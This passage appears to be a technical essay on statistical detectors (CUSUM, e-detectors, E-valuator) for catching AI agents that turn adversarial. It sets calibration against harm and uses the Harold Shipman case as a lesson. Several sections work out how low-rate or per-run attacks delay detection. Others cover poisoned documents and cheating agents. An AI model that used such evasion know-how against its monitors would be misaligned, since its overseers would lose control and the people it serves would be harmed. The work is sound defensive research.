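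If the detector starts each run at zero, dividing the length of a run by the average run length slightly overstates the chance of a false alarm. With a limit of 54, the division gives 0.095% for a 200-step run, but the true chance is roughly 0.065% because the total typically needs about 60 steps to reach the limit. While the total is climbing toward a false alarm, the monitor flags about 20% of the innocent agent's steps, the same share as for a turned agent, so an investigator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether an alarm is false.

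A budget based on staff time is only a starting point, because the right budget also depends on how much harm each step of delay allows.

### From a budget to a limit

The quickest route is the exponential bound from Lorden's analysis, by which a limit of ln γ nats guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For the whole-number CUSUM, which adds 8 for a flagged step and subtracts 1 for an unflagged one, one first needs the exact worth of a unit. It comes from the number *r* above 1 that solves

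0.05 × *r*⁸ + 0.95 × *r*⁻¹ = 1

The solution is *r* = 1.191. With this value, an innocent step multiplies *r* raised to the running total by 1 on average, as it would a likelihood ratio. The average run length is therefore at least *r* raised to the limit. For a limit of 54, this lower bound is about 12,500 steps.

The bound is safe but wasteful. D. Brook and D. A. Evans published an exact method in *Biometrika* in 1972, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) uses it to tune detectors of attacks on sensors. It treats the CUSUM total as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its present one. While the detector is silent, the total is one of the 54 whole numbers from 0 to 53. Let *A*(*i*) be the average number of further steps before an alarm when the total is *i*. Each step takes the total up by 8 or down by 1, so

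*A*(0) = 1 + 0.05 × *A*(8) + 0.95 × *A*(0)

*A*(*i*) = 1 + 0.05 × *A*(*i* + 8) + 0.95 × *A*(*i* − 1), for *i* from 1 to 53

with *A* equal to zero for any total of 54 or more. These are 54 linear equations in 54 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. The answer, *A*(0), is about 211,500 steps, 17 times the bound. Replacing 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.20 and 0.80 gives the detection delay of 64 steps.

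The same chain gives the chance of an alarm within a run of fixed length. The calculation starts with all the probability on a total of 0 and moves it among the 54 totals once per step. The probability remaining after 200 steps is the chance of no alarm, and the rest is the chance of an alarm. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) does this for short factory production runs. If the monitor gives continuous scores, the total can take any value, so its range has to be divided into narrow bins. The error then shrinks with the square of the number of bins, according to *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013).

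The table applies both routes to the fleet of 1,000 agents.

| False alarms in the fleet | Average run length needed | Limit from the bound | Delay | Limit from the equations | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 10,000 | 53 | 63 | 37 | 43 |
| 1 a day | 200,000 | 70 | 84 | 54 | 64 |
| 1 a week | 1,400,000 | 82 | 99 | 65 | 78 |

Solving the equations shortens the delay by about 20 steps in every row, or four harmful acts at an attack rate of 20%. A budget ten times stricter raises the limit by 13 units and adds about 16 steps to the delay, which is a fairly small increase.

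The third way to set the threshold is by simulation. Simulating with artificial verdicts only checks the equations. The wait for a false alarm has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so *n* simulated waits estimate the mean with a 95% margin of error of about 2/√*n* of its value. Halme and Koivunen set their limits with 5,000 simulations in one comparison and 1,000 in another, giving margins of about 3% and 6%.

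Replaying recorded innocent runs is more useful, because real records contain patterns that the equations leave out. But it takes about 400 alarms to estimate an average run length to within 10%, and at one alarm per 200,000 steps that means 80 million recorded steps. A budget per run needs far less. The team notes the highest total that the detector reached in each innocent run and sets the limit so that few runs exceed it. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, work out how many runs this takes. If at most a share α of innocent runs may raise an alarm, and the team accepts a probability δ that its sample misleads it, the smallest usable number of runs is

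ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, the team needs at least 59 runs for a false-alarm chance of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With that minimum, the limit is the highest total from any run. A larger sample lets the team discard a few of the highest totals before setting the limit.

The example fleet produces 2,995 runs in three days, but confirming that they are all benign is harder than collecting them. A single turned agent among them would probably have the highest total, which would then become the threshold for every other agent. METR expected 6% of its presumed-benign labels to be wrong. At that rate, about 180 of the 2,995 runs would be mislabeled as benign.

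### A small error in the flag rate

Every figure so far is based on a monitor that flags exactly 5% of innocent steps. The next table keeps the same weights and the limit of 54, and changes only the true rate at which the monitor flags innocent steps.

| True flag rate on innocent steps | Exponential bound | Average run length | False alarms in a fleet working 200,000 steps a day |
|---|---|---|---|
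| 4% | 125,000 | 1,630,000 | one in 8 days |
| 5% | 12,500 | 211,500 | about one a day |
| 6% | 1,750 | 40,400 | 5 a day |
| 7% | 310 | 10,400 | 19 a day |
| 8% | 65 | 3,470 | 58 a day |

The difference between a 5% and a 7% flag rate would go unnoticed in a small sample, but it multiplies the number of false alarms by 20 and divides the guaranteed run length by 40. The guaranteed run length is *r* to the power of 54, where *r* depends on the flag rate. Going from 5% to 7% lowers *r* from 1.191 to 1.112, which reduces the guarantee to about 310.

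The earlier sample of 1,000 innocent steps put the rate between 3.8% and 6.5%, so the average run length could be anywhere from 2.6 million steps down to 20,000. To know the run length within a factor of two either way, the team would have to measure the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, which takes about 13,000 independent innocent steps. The team can also guard against underestimating the rate by choosing the limit as if the rate were 6.5%. For an average run length of 200,000 steps, this raises the limit from 54 to 73 and the delay from 64 steps to 88, which allows about five more harmful acts. Neither approach helps if normal behaviour drifts after the team has finished measuring.

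### Correlated verdicts

The equations also assume that each verdict is independent of the ones before. Suppose instead that every action produces two steps, such as a command and the check that it worked, and that the monitor always gives both the same verdict. The average run length then falls from 211,500 steps to about 3,600, even though the monitor still flags 5% of innocent steps. This is because each flagged pair adds 16 and each unflagged pair subtracts 2, which is the same as running the original detector on pairs with a limit of 27.

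If each observation depends only on the one before it, the chain can account for this by tracking the latest observation along with the detector's total. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) does this for autocorrelated measurements. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means solving 108 equations instead of 54, using one flag probability after a flagged step and another after an unflagged one. The team can estimate both probabilities from its records.

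The verdict on an agent's step probably depends on more than the step before, since a clean-up job can produce false positives for 40 steps. Block resampling handles this without a model of the dependence. The team cuts its innocent records into blocks longer than a typical cluster of false positives, so that the clusters stay intact. It then draws blocks at random with replacement, joins them into long artificial records and counts the detector's alarms on those. If the detector restarts with each run, whole runs are the natural blocks. Resampling can't produce a kind of cluster that the records lack, though, and if they contain only three long clean-up jobs, the false-alarm estimate depends almost entirely on those three.

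Thinning is a cruder method in which the detector reads only every second or every tenth verdict, far enough apart to be nearly independent. In the example with paired steps, this loses no evidence because the second verdict of each pair repeats the first. When verdicts are only loosely related, thinning discards evidence. A detector that reads every tenth step then needs about ten times as many steps to catch a turned agent, and the agent may have finished its run by then.

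### Guarantees that survive dependence

Some guarantees do not require independence because they rest on e-processes. An e-process is any running quantity that never falls below zero and whose average, whenever one chooses to stop, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. One example is the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at each step that the agent has turned. In the running example, each flagged step multiplies the money by 4 and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.842. If the monitor flags 5% of innocent steps, the average factor is 1 and the bet is fair. Ville's inequality (1939) states that, if nothing has changed, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the agent never turns, an alarm set at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding, however long the agent runs.

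The game stays fair or worse only if the chance of a flag at each step, given everything before it, is at most 5%. That chance may vary from step to step and depend on the past. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) illustrates this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning changes with form and injuries. The paper assumes only that the team's chance of winning never exceeded 49% before the change, and its detector finds the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

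This condition is stricter than it may seem. In the example with paired steps, a flag on the first step makes a flag on the second certain, so the chance given the past is 100% and the guarantee no longer holds. The clean-up job also violates the condition. A team could raise the assumed ceiling from 5% to 10%, but then each of a turned agent's steps provides 0.044 nats of evidence instead of 0.140, and detection takes about three times as long. It is better to set a separate ceiling for each kind of step, say 30% for deletions and 4% for the rest, as long as the detector applies it before it receives the verdict.

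A single e-process that starts with the run has the same weakness as Wald's test without a lower limit, because the gambler has lost nearly everything by the time the agent turns. Shin and colleagues therefore give the gambler a new dollar at every step. They call the result an e-detector, which means that while the agent is cooperative, its average value at any stopping time is at most the average number of steps taken. If the alarm sounds at a value of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 steps. The total money from all the dollars is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and the largest amount from any one dollar is CUSUM. Since the total is never smaller than its largest part, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend it when too little is known about normal behaviour to calculate a tighter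 threshold for CUSUM.

In their simulations, the share of ones in a yes-or-no stream rose from 50% to 60%, and the target average run length was 500. A CUSUM given the new rate and an exact threshold took 91 observations to detect the change in its worst case. A generalised likelihood ratio detector that was not given the rate took 124. The e-detector, also without the new rate and using the off-the-shelf threshold, had a delay between those two for an early change and often a shorter delay than CUSUM for a late one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the behaviour before the change is also unknown.

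An e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a much stronger guarantee than an e-detector's limit on how often false alarms occur. One can get this guarantee for an unknown change point by splitting a single dollar among bets on all possible change points. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives step *j* a share of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1. The bet that starts at step 201 then has only 1/40,602 of a dollar and needs 10.6 nats more evidence to reach the threshold than a bet that starts with the whole dollar. Each delay below is the evidence needed divided by 0.140 nats per step.

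| Promise | Evidence needed, in nats | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| At most one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average | 9.2 | 66 |
| At most a 1% chance of a false alarm in a 200-step run | 9.9 | 71 |
| At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, agent turns at step 201 | 15.2 | 109 |
| The same, agent turns at step 10,001 | 23.0 | 165 |

For runs of known length, the stronger guarantee has almost no downside. By the e-detector's defining property, the chance of a false alarm within 200 steps is at most 200 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 20,000 limits it to at most 1%. A team that restarts its detector with every run has little need for a guarantee that lasts forever.

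### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues apply these ideas to agents whose steps already receive scores from a verifier, a model that estimates after each step whether the agent is on course to succeed. Their null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. At step *t*, a small classifier trained on past runs with known outcomes estimates the probability of failure from all the scores so far. They convert this probability into a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores, just as for single steps. Because the classifier takes the whole sequence as input, the scores may depend on each other in any way.

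If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the probability of a false alarm to at most α. An estimated ratio doesn't have this guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a second set of successful runs, using the counting rule described earlier. This method works for any score, including a CUSUM total. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of successful runs will ever raise an alarm.

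On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, within the permitted false-alarm rate of 40%. Treating the verifier's raw score as a probability stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. A version of Ville's threshold on the estimated ratio stopped 84% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 41%, just over the limit. The counting rule applied to raw scores stayed within the limit but stopped only 36% of failing runs. On mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Simpler designs may do as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a single calibrated threshold on the score was competitive with E-valuator.

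False-alarm rates of 30% or 40% are acceptable for saving compute on wrong answers, but far too high for accusing agents of misconduct. E-valuator, like Wald's test, also decides which of two kinds a whole run belongs to. An agent that turns at step 201 will have produced 200 steps of scores typical of a good run, and the classifier can discount those scores only if its training runs include agents that turned late.

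### Monitoring by betting

All these methods need to know in advance what to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler learn it during the run. Before each observation, the program guesses where the stream may have changed, trains a classifier to tell the earlier part from the later part, and bets that the next observation will resemble the later part. When the observation arrives, the return on the bet is its classifier score minus the average score of a fixed calibration set of normal examples. The money follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

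*M*ₙ = (1 + *M*ₙ₋₁) × (1 + 0.5 × return)

The program can change its guess any number of times because it places each bet before the outcome is known. But it must not train on the calibration set, because that would make the comparison unfair.

Because that set only approximates normal behaviour, the average run length is guaranteed to reach its target only as the set grows. Zhou and colleagues tested smaller sets on 2,000 simulated streams with no change. Every combination of set size and target run length met the target except a set of 10 examples with a target of 10,000. They used 30 examples in their experiments.

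Those experiments covered restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%, bird photographs in which yellow bills or white crowns became more common, and clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe before and after a model update. On the reviews, the version that learned fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions to track, and it soon included one about whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. On the clinical notes, a version that compared numerical representations of the text did better, because the update had changed the notes' whole structure. Learning monitors beat fixed ones in most comparisons, and on the reviews they even beat one given a written description of the true change. The language-model version cost between $1.64 and $13.59 for a typical stream.

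Using this on agents raises several difficulties. The theory assumes independent observations, and the program places no bets during the first 30 to 75 observations, so an agent that turns early could pass for normal. The program also reacts to changes of any kind, even those like the scribe's update, which doctors considered an improvement.

The fixed stake of 0.5 is also cautious. If the program bet on the running example's yes-or-no flags, a flagged step would multiply the money by 1.475 and an unflagged one by 0.975. A turned agent would yield 0.057 nats per step, less than half the usual 0.140, and the delay for an average run length of 10,000 would grow from about 66 steps to 160. Thirty calibration examples are also too few for rare flags. About one set in five would contain no flagged steps. With such a set, the program would never lose money on an unflagged step, and it would typically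 raise a false alarm on an innocent agent within a few hundred steps. Thirty examples give a much better estimate of the average for the simulated scores, which were spread around the middle of their range.

### Many agents at once

The simplest correction for a fleet is to divide one false-alarm budget among all the agents. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that if each of *K* agents has its own e-detector with a threshold of *K*/β, the expected number of false alarms across the whole fleet is at most β per time step. With 1,000 agents and one false alarm per 200 steps (β = 1/200), the threshold is 200,000, the same as the daily count gave.

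They also prove that no such budget can control the share of false alarms among those raised. Any detector with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm on an innocent agent. If no agent in the fleet has turned, the first alarm must be false, however long it took. The share can be controlled only relative to how long the team expects to watch. For a watch of at most 200 steps and an expected false share of at most 5%, their rule for 1,000 agents sets a threshold of 4 million for reporting one agent, 2 million each for two, and 400,000 each for ten, so each agent is easier to report when others also look suspicious. In simulations with 100 streams, this rule found more of the true changes, and found them sooner, than a CUSUM method adjusted to give the same protection.

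Sometimes many agents turn adversarial together, for instance when they all read the same poisoned document. Because their evidence then concerns one event, pooling it detects the change faster. The SUM-CuSum rule, which Halme and Koivunen describe, adds the CUSUM totals of all the streams and compares the sum with a single limit. It works even if the agents do not turn at exactly the same step.

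When the running example's monitor runs on 100 agents, a second detector can track the sum of their totals. An innocent agent's total averages 3.3 units, so the sum averages about 330 when all the agents are innocent, with a standard deviation of about 54 if they are independent. Suppose the limit for the sum is five standard deviations above that average. If 20 agents turn at once, the sum rises by 16 units per step and reaches the limit in about 17 steps, compared with 64 for one agent's own detector at its limit of 54. If only one agent turns, the sum takes about 340 steps to reach its limit, because that limit allows for random variation in the other 99 totals. A fleet therefore needs both a detector for each agent and one for the sum, with the false-alarm budget divided between them.

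Pooling also magnifies harmless events that affect every agent. If a new tool's output looked suspicious to the monitor, all 100 totals would rise on the same morning. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow the agents to be dependent, but they require each innocent agent's detector to remain valid given everything seen across the fleet. The new tool would violate that condition, because a surge of flags on some agents would make flags on the others more likely.

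## Harm done before the alarm

A delay of 66 steps can mean 66 harmful acts or fewer than one, depending on how often the agent attacks. The principals bear the cost of the damage, and the delay is only one factor in it. If the agent goes on working for *s* steps between the alarm and the stop, then on average

harm = attack rate × (detection delay + *s*) × cost per act

A lower attack rate also lengthens the delay, because the monitor has less to flag. The table uses Lorden's first-order formula for the delay, with an average run length of 10,000 steps and a detector tuned to each attack rate.

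| Attack rate | Flag rate | Information per step | Delay | Harmful acts before the alarm | Harmful acts if the agent works 10 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.91 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 13 | 15 |
| 5% | 8.75% | 0.0122 | 754 | 38 | 38 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.00057 | 16,300 | 163 | 163 |

The slowest attacker does over 30 times as much harm before the alarm as the fastest. A low attack rate produces fewer extra flags, and each flag is weaker evidence. When the flag rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, a flag is only 1.15 times as likely from a turned agent as from a cooperative one. The two effects multiply, so for small attack rates *a* the information per step is about 5.9*a*². Halving the attack rate therefore roughly quadruples the delay and doubles the total number of harmful acts.

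These figures hold only if the team guessed the attack rate correctly. If an agent attacks on 2% of steps, a detector tuned to that rate would allow about 85 harmful acts. The CUSUM built for a 20% rate, with its limit of 54, takes about 20,000 steps to catch the same agent and allows about 400 harmful acts.

Stopping the agent slowly matters most when it attacks often. In the last column, taking ten extra steps to stop it triples the harm at an attack rate of 100% but makes almost no difference at 1%.

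### Short and long deployments

The time left in a deployment limits how much harm an agent can do. If 200 steps remain when it turns adversarial, an attack rate of 1% produces at most two harmful acts on average, and 5% produces at most ten. The most harmful attack rate is about 10%, at which the average detection delay is about as long as the rest of the run and the agent commits up to 21 harmful acts. With 10,000 steps remaining, the most harmful rate is about 1.3%, and the agent commits up to about 128 harmful acts. The worst case grows roughly with the square root of the time remaining, so 50 times as many steps allow only about six times the harm.

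The cap applies to each run separately. A model that turns adversarial at the start of every 200-step run and attacks on 1% of steps will commit two harmful acts per run. If the detector restarts with each run, this will continue indefinitely with hardly any alarms. A detector that carried its total from one run to the next would catch the model after about 80 runs.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves a similar square-root limit on harm for a mixture monitor that permanently stops the agent at an alarm. The limit holds for any pattern of attacks, but covers only harmful events above the normal rate that the monitor assumes. A monitor that assumes a single attack rate has no such limit, and a steady attacker below that rate can do harm that grows in proportion to the length of the deployment.

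The paper also reports a live test of both monitors, on 48 deployments of 24 banking tasks each. An outside attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current total. Violations averaged 12.00 per deployment with no monitor, 4.71 with the fixed monitor and 3.81 with the mixture. Part of this reduction came from the agents doing less work, since those under the mixture monitor completed an average of 12.21 tasks before the stop. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without attacks.

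### Choosing the threshold by cost

A team that can put a price on harm can calculate its alarm threshold instead of choosing a false-alarm budget. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *c* the cost of a harmful act and ρ the chance that a cooperative agent turns at any given step. With an average run length of γ, false alarms cost *F*/γ per step. Each step of delay after a change costs *a* × *c* on average, and the delay grows as ln γ divided by the information per step, *I*. The average cost per step is therefore

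*F*/γ + ρ × *a* × *c* × (ln γ)/*I* + a constant

and it is lowest when

γ = (*F* × *I*)/(ρ × *a* × *c*)

The constant covers the error in the first-order formula and the harm done between the alarm and the stop. Neither depends much on the threshold, so the constant has little effect on which threshold is best.

Suppose a false alarm costs $100 of an engineer's time, a harmful act costs $700, and an agent turns adversarial once in 100,000 steps. About 0.2% of 200-step runs would then include a turn. At an attack rate of 20%, the best average run length is 100 × 0.140/(0.00001 × 0.2 × 700), or about 10,000 steps. The whole-number CUSUM reaches this with a limit of 37.

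The next table shows what happens if the $700 is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Costs are per 100,000 steps, in which the agent turns adversarial once on average. The run lengths and delays come from the exact equations.

| Limit | Average run length | Delay | Total cost if an act costs $70 | If it costs $700 | If it costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,100 | 27 | $9,700 | $13,000 | **$47,000** |
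| 37 | 10,800 | 43 | $1,500 | **$6,900** | $61,000 |
| 50 | 105,000 | 59 | **$900** | $8,400 | $83,000 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. A tenfold change in the cost of an act moves the best limit by 13 units, which changes the harm before an alarm by about three acts. A team that used the limit of 37 when an act cost $7,000 would pay about 30% more than necessary. If an act cost $70, the team would pay about two thirds more than necessary, though the amounts are small. A tenfold error in the cost of a false alarm or in the chance of turning also moves the limit by 13 units, because only the ratio *F*/(ρ*c*) enters the formula.

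With the limit of 37, the detector raises roughly ten false alarms for every real one. For the values used here, this is close to the best ratio, which is *a* × *c*/(*I* × *F*). The best ratio doesn't depend on the chance that an agent turns, so if agents turned ten times less often, the best threshold would rise just enough to keep the ratio the same.

Factories have used costs to choose control chart settings for decades. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) extends a 1986 model by Lorenzen and Vance. Its inputs include the hourly cost of poor quality while the process is out of control, the cost of investigating a false alarm, and the cost of each sample. When monitoring an agent, the cost of a sample would be the price of one call to the monitor.

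A team can also reduce the harm from each act by making it reversible. The system in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* responds to a CUSUM alarm by returning the agent to a saved checkpoint before it delivers its answer. Most of the loss is then the work done since the checkpoint. The team still has to pick a checkpoint from before the change, and CUSUM gives only an approximate change point. The paper cites earlier research in which reading failed runs afterwards identified the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time.

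### Harm that does not add up

The formula assumes that the tenth harmful act costs as much as the first. Some harm grows with time instead. An intruder may use each stolen password to get more, and Vaid's agents learned to cheat from one another's accepted cheats. For such cases, Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty introduced by H. Vincent Poor, in which a delay of *d* steps costs

(β^*d* − 1)/(β − 1)

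If β is 1.05, each step of delay adds a penalty 5% larger than the step before. The total penalty for a 43-step delay is then 143 times that for a one-step delay, and for an 86-step delay it is about 1,300 times. Poor proved that a small change to CUSUM minimises the worst-case average of this penalty for a required average run length. The modified detector adds ln β, here 0.049 nats, to its total at every step. One flagged step then outweighs about 12 unflagged ones instead of eight, so the effect of old flags fades more slowly.

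In the running example, a cooperative agent's total falls by an average of 0.094 nats per step. If the harm grew by more than about 10% per step, ln β would exceed 0.094 and the total would tend to rise even if the agent hadn't changed. The detector would then act partly as a timer, stopping the agent for inspection every so often regardless of the verdicts. *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) treats the Bayesian version of this problem as risk-sensitive control, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and extends it to a wider range of priors for the change point.

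When β is below 1, each further step of delay adds less harm than the one before. This fits a leaked customer database, since the second copy does much less damage than the first. In the running example, when β is below 1/4, even a flagged step leaves the modified total below zero, so earlier verdicts no longer count. The detector can then alarm only on a single flag, which means a false alarm every 20 steps.

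In the extreme case, a single act causes the whole loss. In the running example, a turned agent commits its first harmful act about five steps after the change point on average. A CUSUM with a limit of 37 needs at least five flagged steps to go from zero to an alarm, so it could raise one before the first harmful act only if the monitor happened to flag several innocent steps shortly beforehand. Lowering the limit can't solve this, because the monitor misses 20% of harmful acts, and a verdict on a completed act comes too late to prevent it. If an act costs $7 million and the other numbers stay the same, the cost formula gives a best average run length of one step, which means somebody would have to review everything the agent does.

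Actions such as sending money, publishing data or deleting backups therefore need approval before they run. But reviewers can still approve unsafe actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studied cases in which each action is allowed but the actions together break a rule. Human reviewers approved the unsafe action in 22 of 80 such cases when the interface showed the cumulative consequences, and in 29 of 80 in the comparison group. This difference could be due to chance.

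An automated monitor in the same paper detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, with five false alerts in 120 runs. Without its record of what earlier actions had done, it detected only 16. An approval gate may therefore need a record of the effects of the agent's actions, but not of how suspicious the agent has seemed. The gate also reduced the legitimate work done by one of the two small models tested, which completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the gate and 104 without it.

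The software also has to enforce the approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, a second action launched in parallel could take effect before the person had decided. In tests designed to expose the flaw, live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and so did not trigger it. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action with external effects must pass through. It blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per action.

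### The case of Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims and asked statisticians whether anyone could have detected him earlier.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker, a professor commissioned to review Shipman's practice, counted the death certificates that Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his surgery. Baker compared this count with the number expected from other local doctors' records. By 1998, the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group that the inquiry later confirmed.

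In 2003, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a risk-adjusted SPRT to these figures. The test compared two hypotheses, that Shipman's patients were dying at the expected rate and that they were dying at twice that rate. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the log-likelihood ratio is

(deaths × ln 2) − expected deaths

By the end of 1984, Shipman had signed 105 certificates for patients in this age group, against an expected 59.2. The total was therefore 72.8 − 59.2, or 13.6 nats. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If all of them are tested, keeping the chance of accusing even one innocent doctor below 5% requires a limit of ln(27,000/0.05), or 13.2 nats, which Shipman's total had just passed.

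Spiegelhalter and Best put the alarm slightly later, at the end of 1985. By then 64 of the 260 confirmed or probable victims had died, and the arrest was still 13 years away. But nobody could have run the test at the time, because no one collected death rates for individual doctors.

Sixty-four deaths is also a terrible result for a detector that works as designed. Murder is irreversible, so a test that needs a pattern of deaths can only limit how many more follow. The inquiry recommended examining each death more closely as well as monitoring death rates. Checking every death could in principle have exposed the first murder, though too late to save that patient.

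The inquiry also commissioned a trial of routine monitoring. In *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London used CUSUM charts to track deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. They set one threshold to detect a rise of two standard deviations in the death rate of a doctor's patients, with an estimated detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed it. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold on a chart designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations. If the same share of doctors had crossed this stricter threshold nationally, nearly 300 innocent doctors would have come under suspicion within seven years.

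Shipman's rate of excess deaths varied a great deal. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports around ten a year in the early 1990s, which was 1.7 standard deviations above the norm and less than either chart was designed to detect. By 1998 the rate was nearly 40 a year, 6.6 standard deviations above the norm.

Five of the 11 other doctors flagged by the stricter chart worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year each crossed the threshold. Each had between 16 and 29 more patient deaths than expected that year, so all five looked worse than Shipman had in the early 1990s. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes had too little detail for either to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

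Nursing homes probably explained the five doctors' high death rates. More than a third of the deaths among their patients occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth of deaths nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates. The calculation of expected deaths had allowed for patients' ages but not for where they lived. Billett and colleagues called the investigation "time-consuming and costly", even though it covered only five doctors and one year for each.

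## When normal behaviour changes too

The calculations so far assume that the monitor flags a constant 5% of innocent steps. In a real deployment that rate changes, and an agent that has done nothing wrong can set off the alarm because its work has changed.

### Why an innocent agent's flag rate moves

Normal behaviour probably changes most often because the agent's task changes. Suppose 80% of an agent's steps are routine editing, of which the monitor flags 2.5%, and the other 20% are clean-up work, of which it flags 15%. The overall flag rate is 5%. If the agent's principals assign it only clean-up work for a week, the rate triples to 15%, although neither the agent nor the monitor has changed. New tools and new users can also raise the rate. An unfamiliar tool may look suspicious to the monitor, and a system administrator asks for more deletions than a copywriter does.

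A new version of the model may retry more often after errors. An updated monitor can shift the rate without any change in the agent, and even a small shift greatly changes the number of false alarms.

Memory is a less obvious cause of changes in normal behaviour. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on scenarios in which a stored preference, such as impatience or thriftiness, was irrelevant to the task. The preference still changed the values the agents passed to their tools. Rates of degraded values ranged from 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect, so it is probably weaker in ordinary use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower process, in which an agent repeatedly summarises its notes and loses detail each time,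 until a remembered preference no longer matches what the user said.

### A harmless rise and a turn

CUSUM adds up verdicts regardless of their cause. If a new task raises the flag rate to 20%, the alarm comes after 64 steps on average, the same as when the agent turns adversarial.

Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, worked out how much delay is needed to tell a bad change from a harmless one. They assume that one change occurs, either bad or harmless, and that the designer knows the distribution each would produce. The detector must have an average run length of at least γ both before any change and after the harmless one. For large γ, the delay in detecting a bad change is at least about ln γ divided by the smaller of two quantities: the information per step that separates the bad change from normal behaviour, and the information per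 step that separates it from the harmless change. The table applies this bound to a turned agent with a flag rate of 20%.

| Flag rate after the harmless change | Mean steps to a false alarm, CUSUM with a limit of 54 | Information separating it from a turned agent | Minimum delay for γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 211,500 | 0.140 | 66 |
| 10% | 730 | 0.044 | 207 |
| 15% | 130 | 0.009 | 1,020 |
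| 20% | 64 | 0 | unlimited |

In the last row, the verdicts have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can separate them.

A harmless task can also raise the flag rate further than an attack does. If it pushed the rate to 30%, the ordinary CUSUM would soon raise a false alarm. A second CUSUM could test whether 20% fits the verdicts better than 30%, but its total would climb during normal work at 5%, because 5% is closer to 20% than to 30%. Chen and colleagues therefore start the second CUSUM only when the first reaches its limit, and raise the alarm when the second reaches its own. In this example, the delay is at most about 420 steps to leading order. A quicker version runs both from the start and resets the second to zero whenever the first returns to zero.

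### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline is estimated from one reference period. It can reveal slow changes as well as sudden ones, but any lasting harmless rise in the flag rate causes repeated false alarms. A moving window instead uses the flag rate over, say, the last 500 steps as the baseline, so the false alarms stop once the window contains only steps from after the harmless change. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) treats fixed and continually updated estimates as the extremes of a trade-off between bias and variance, and notes that fixed estimates need a lot of data to detect shifts well.

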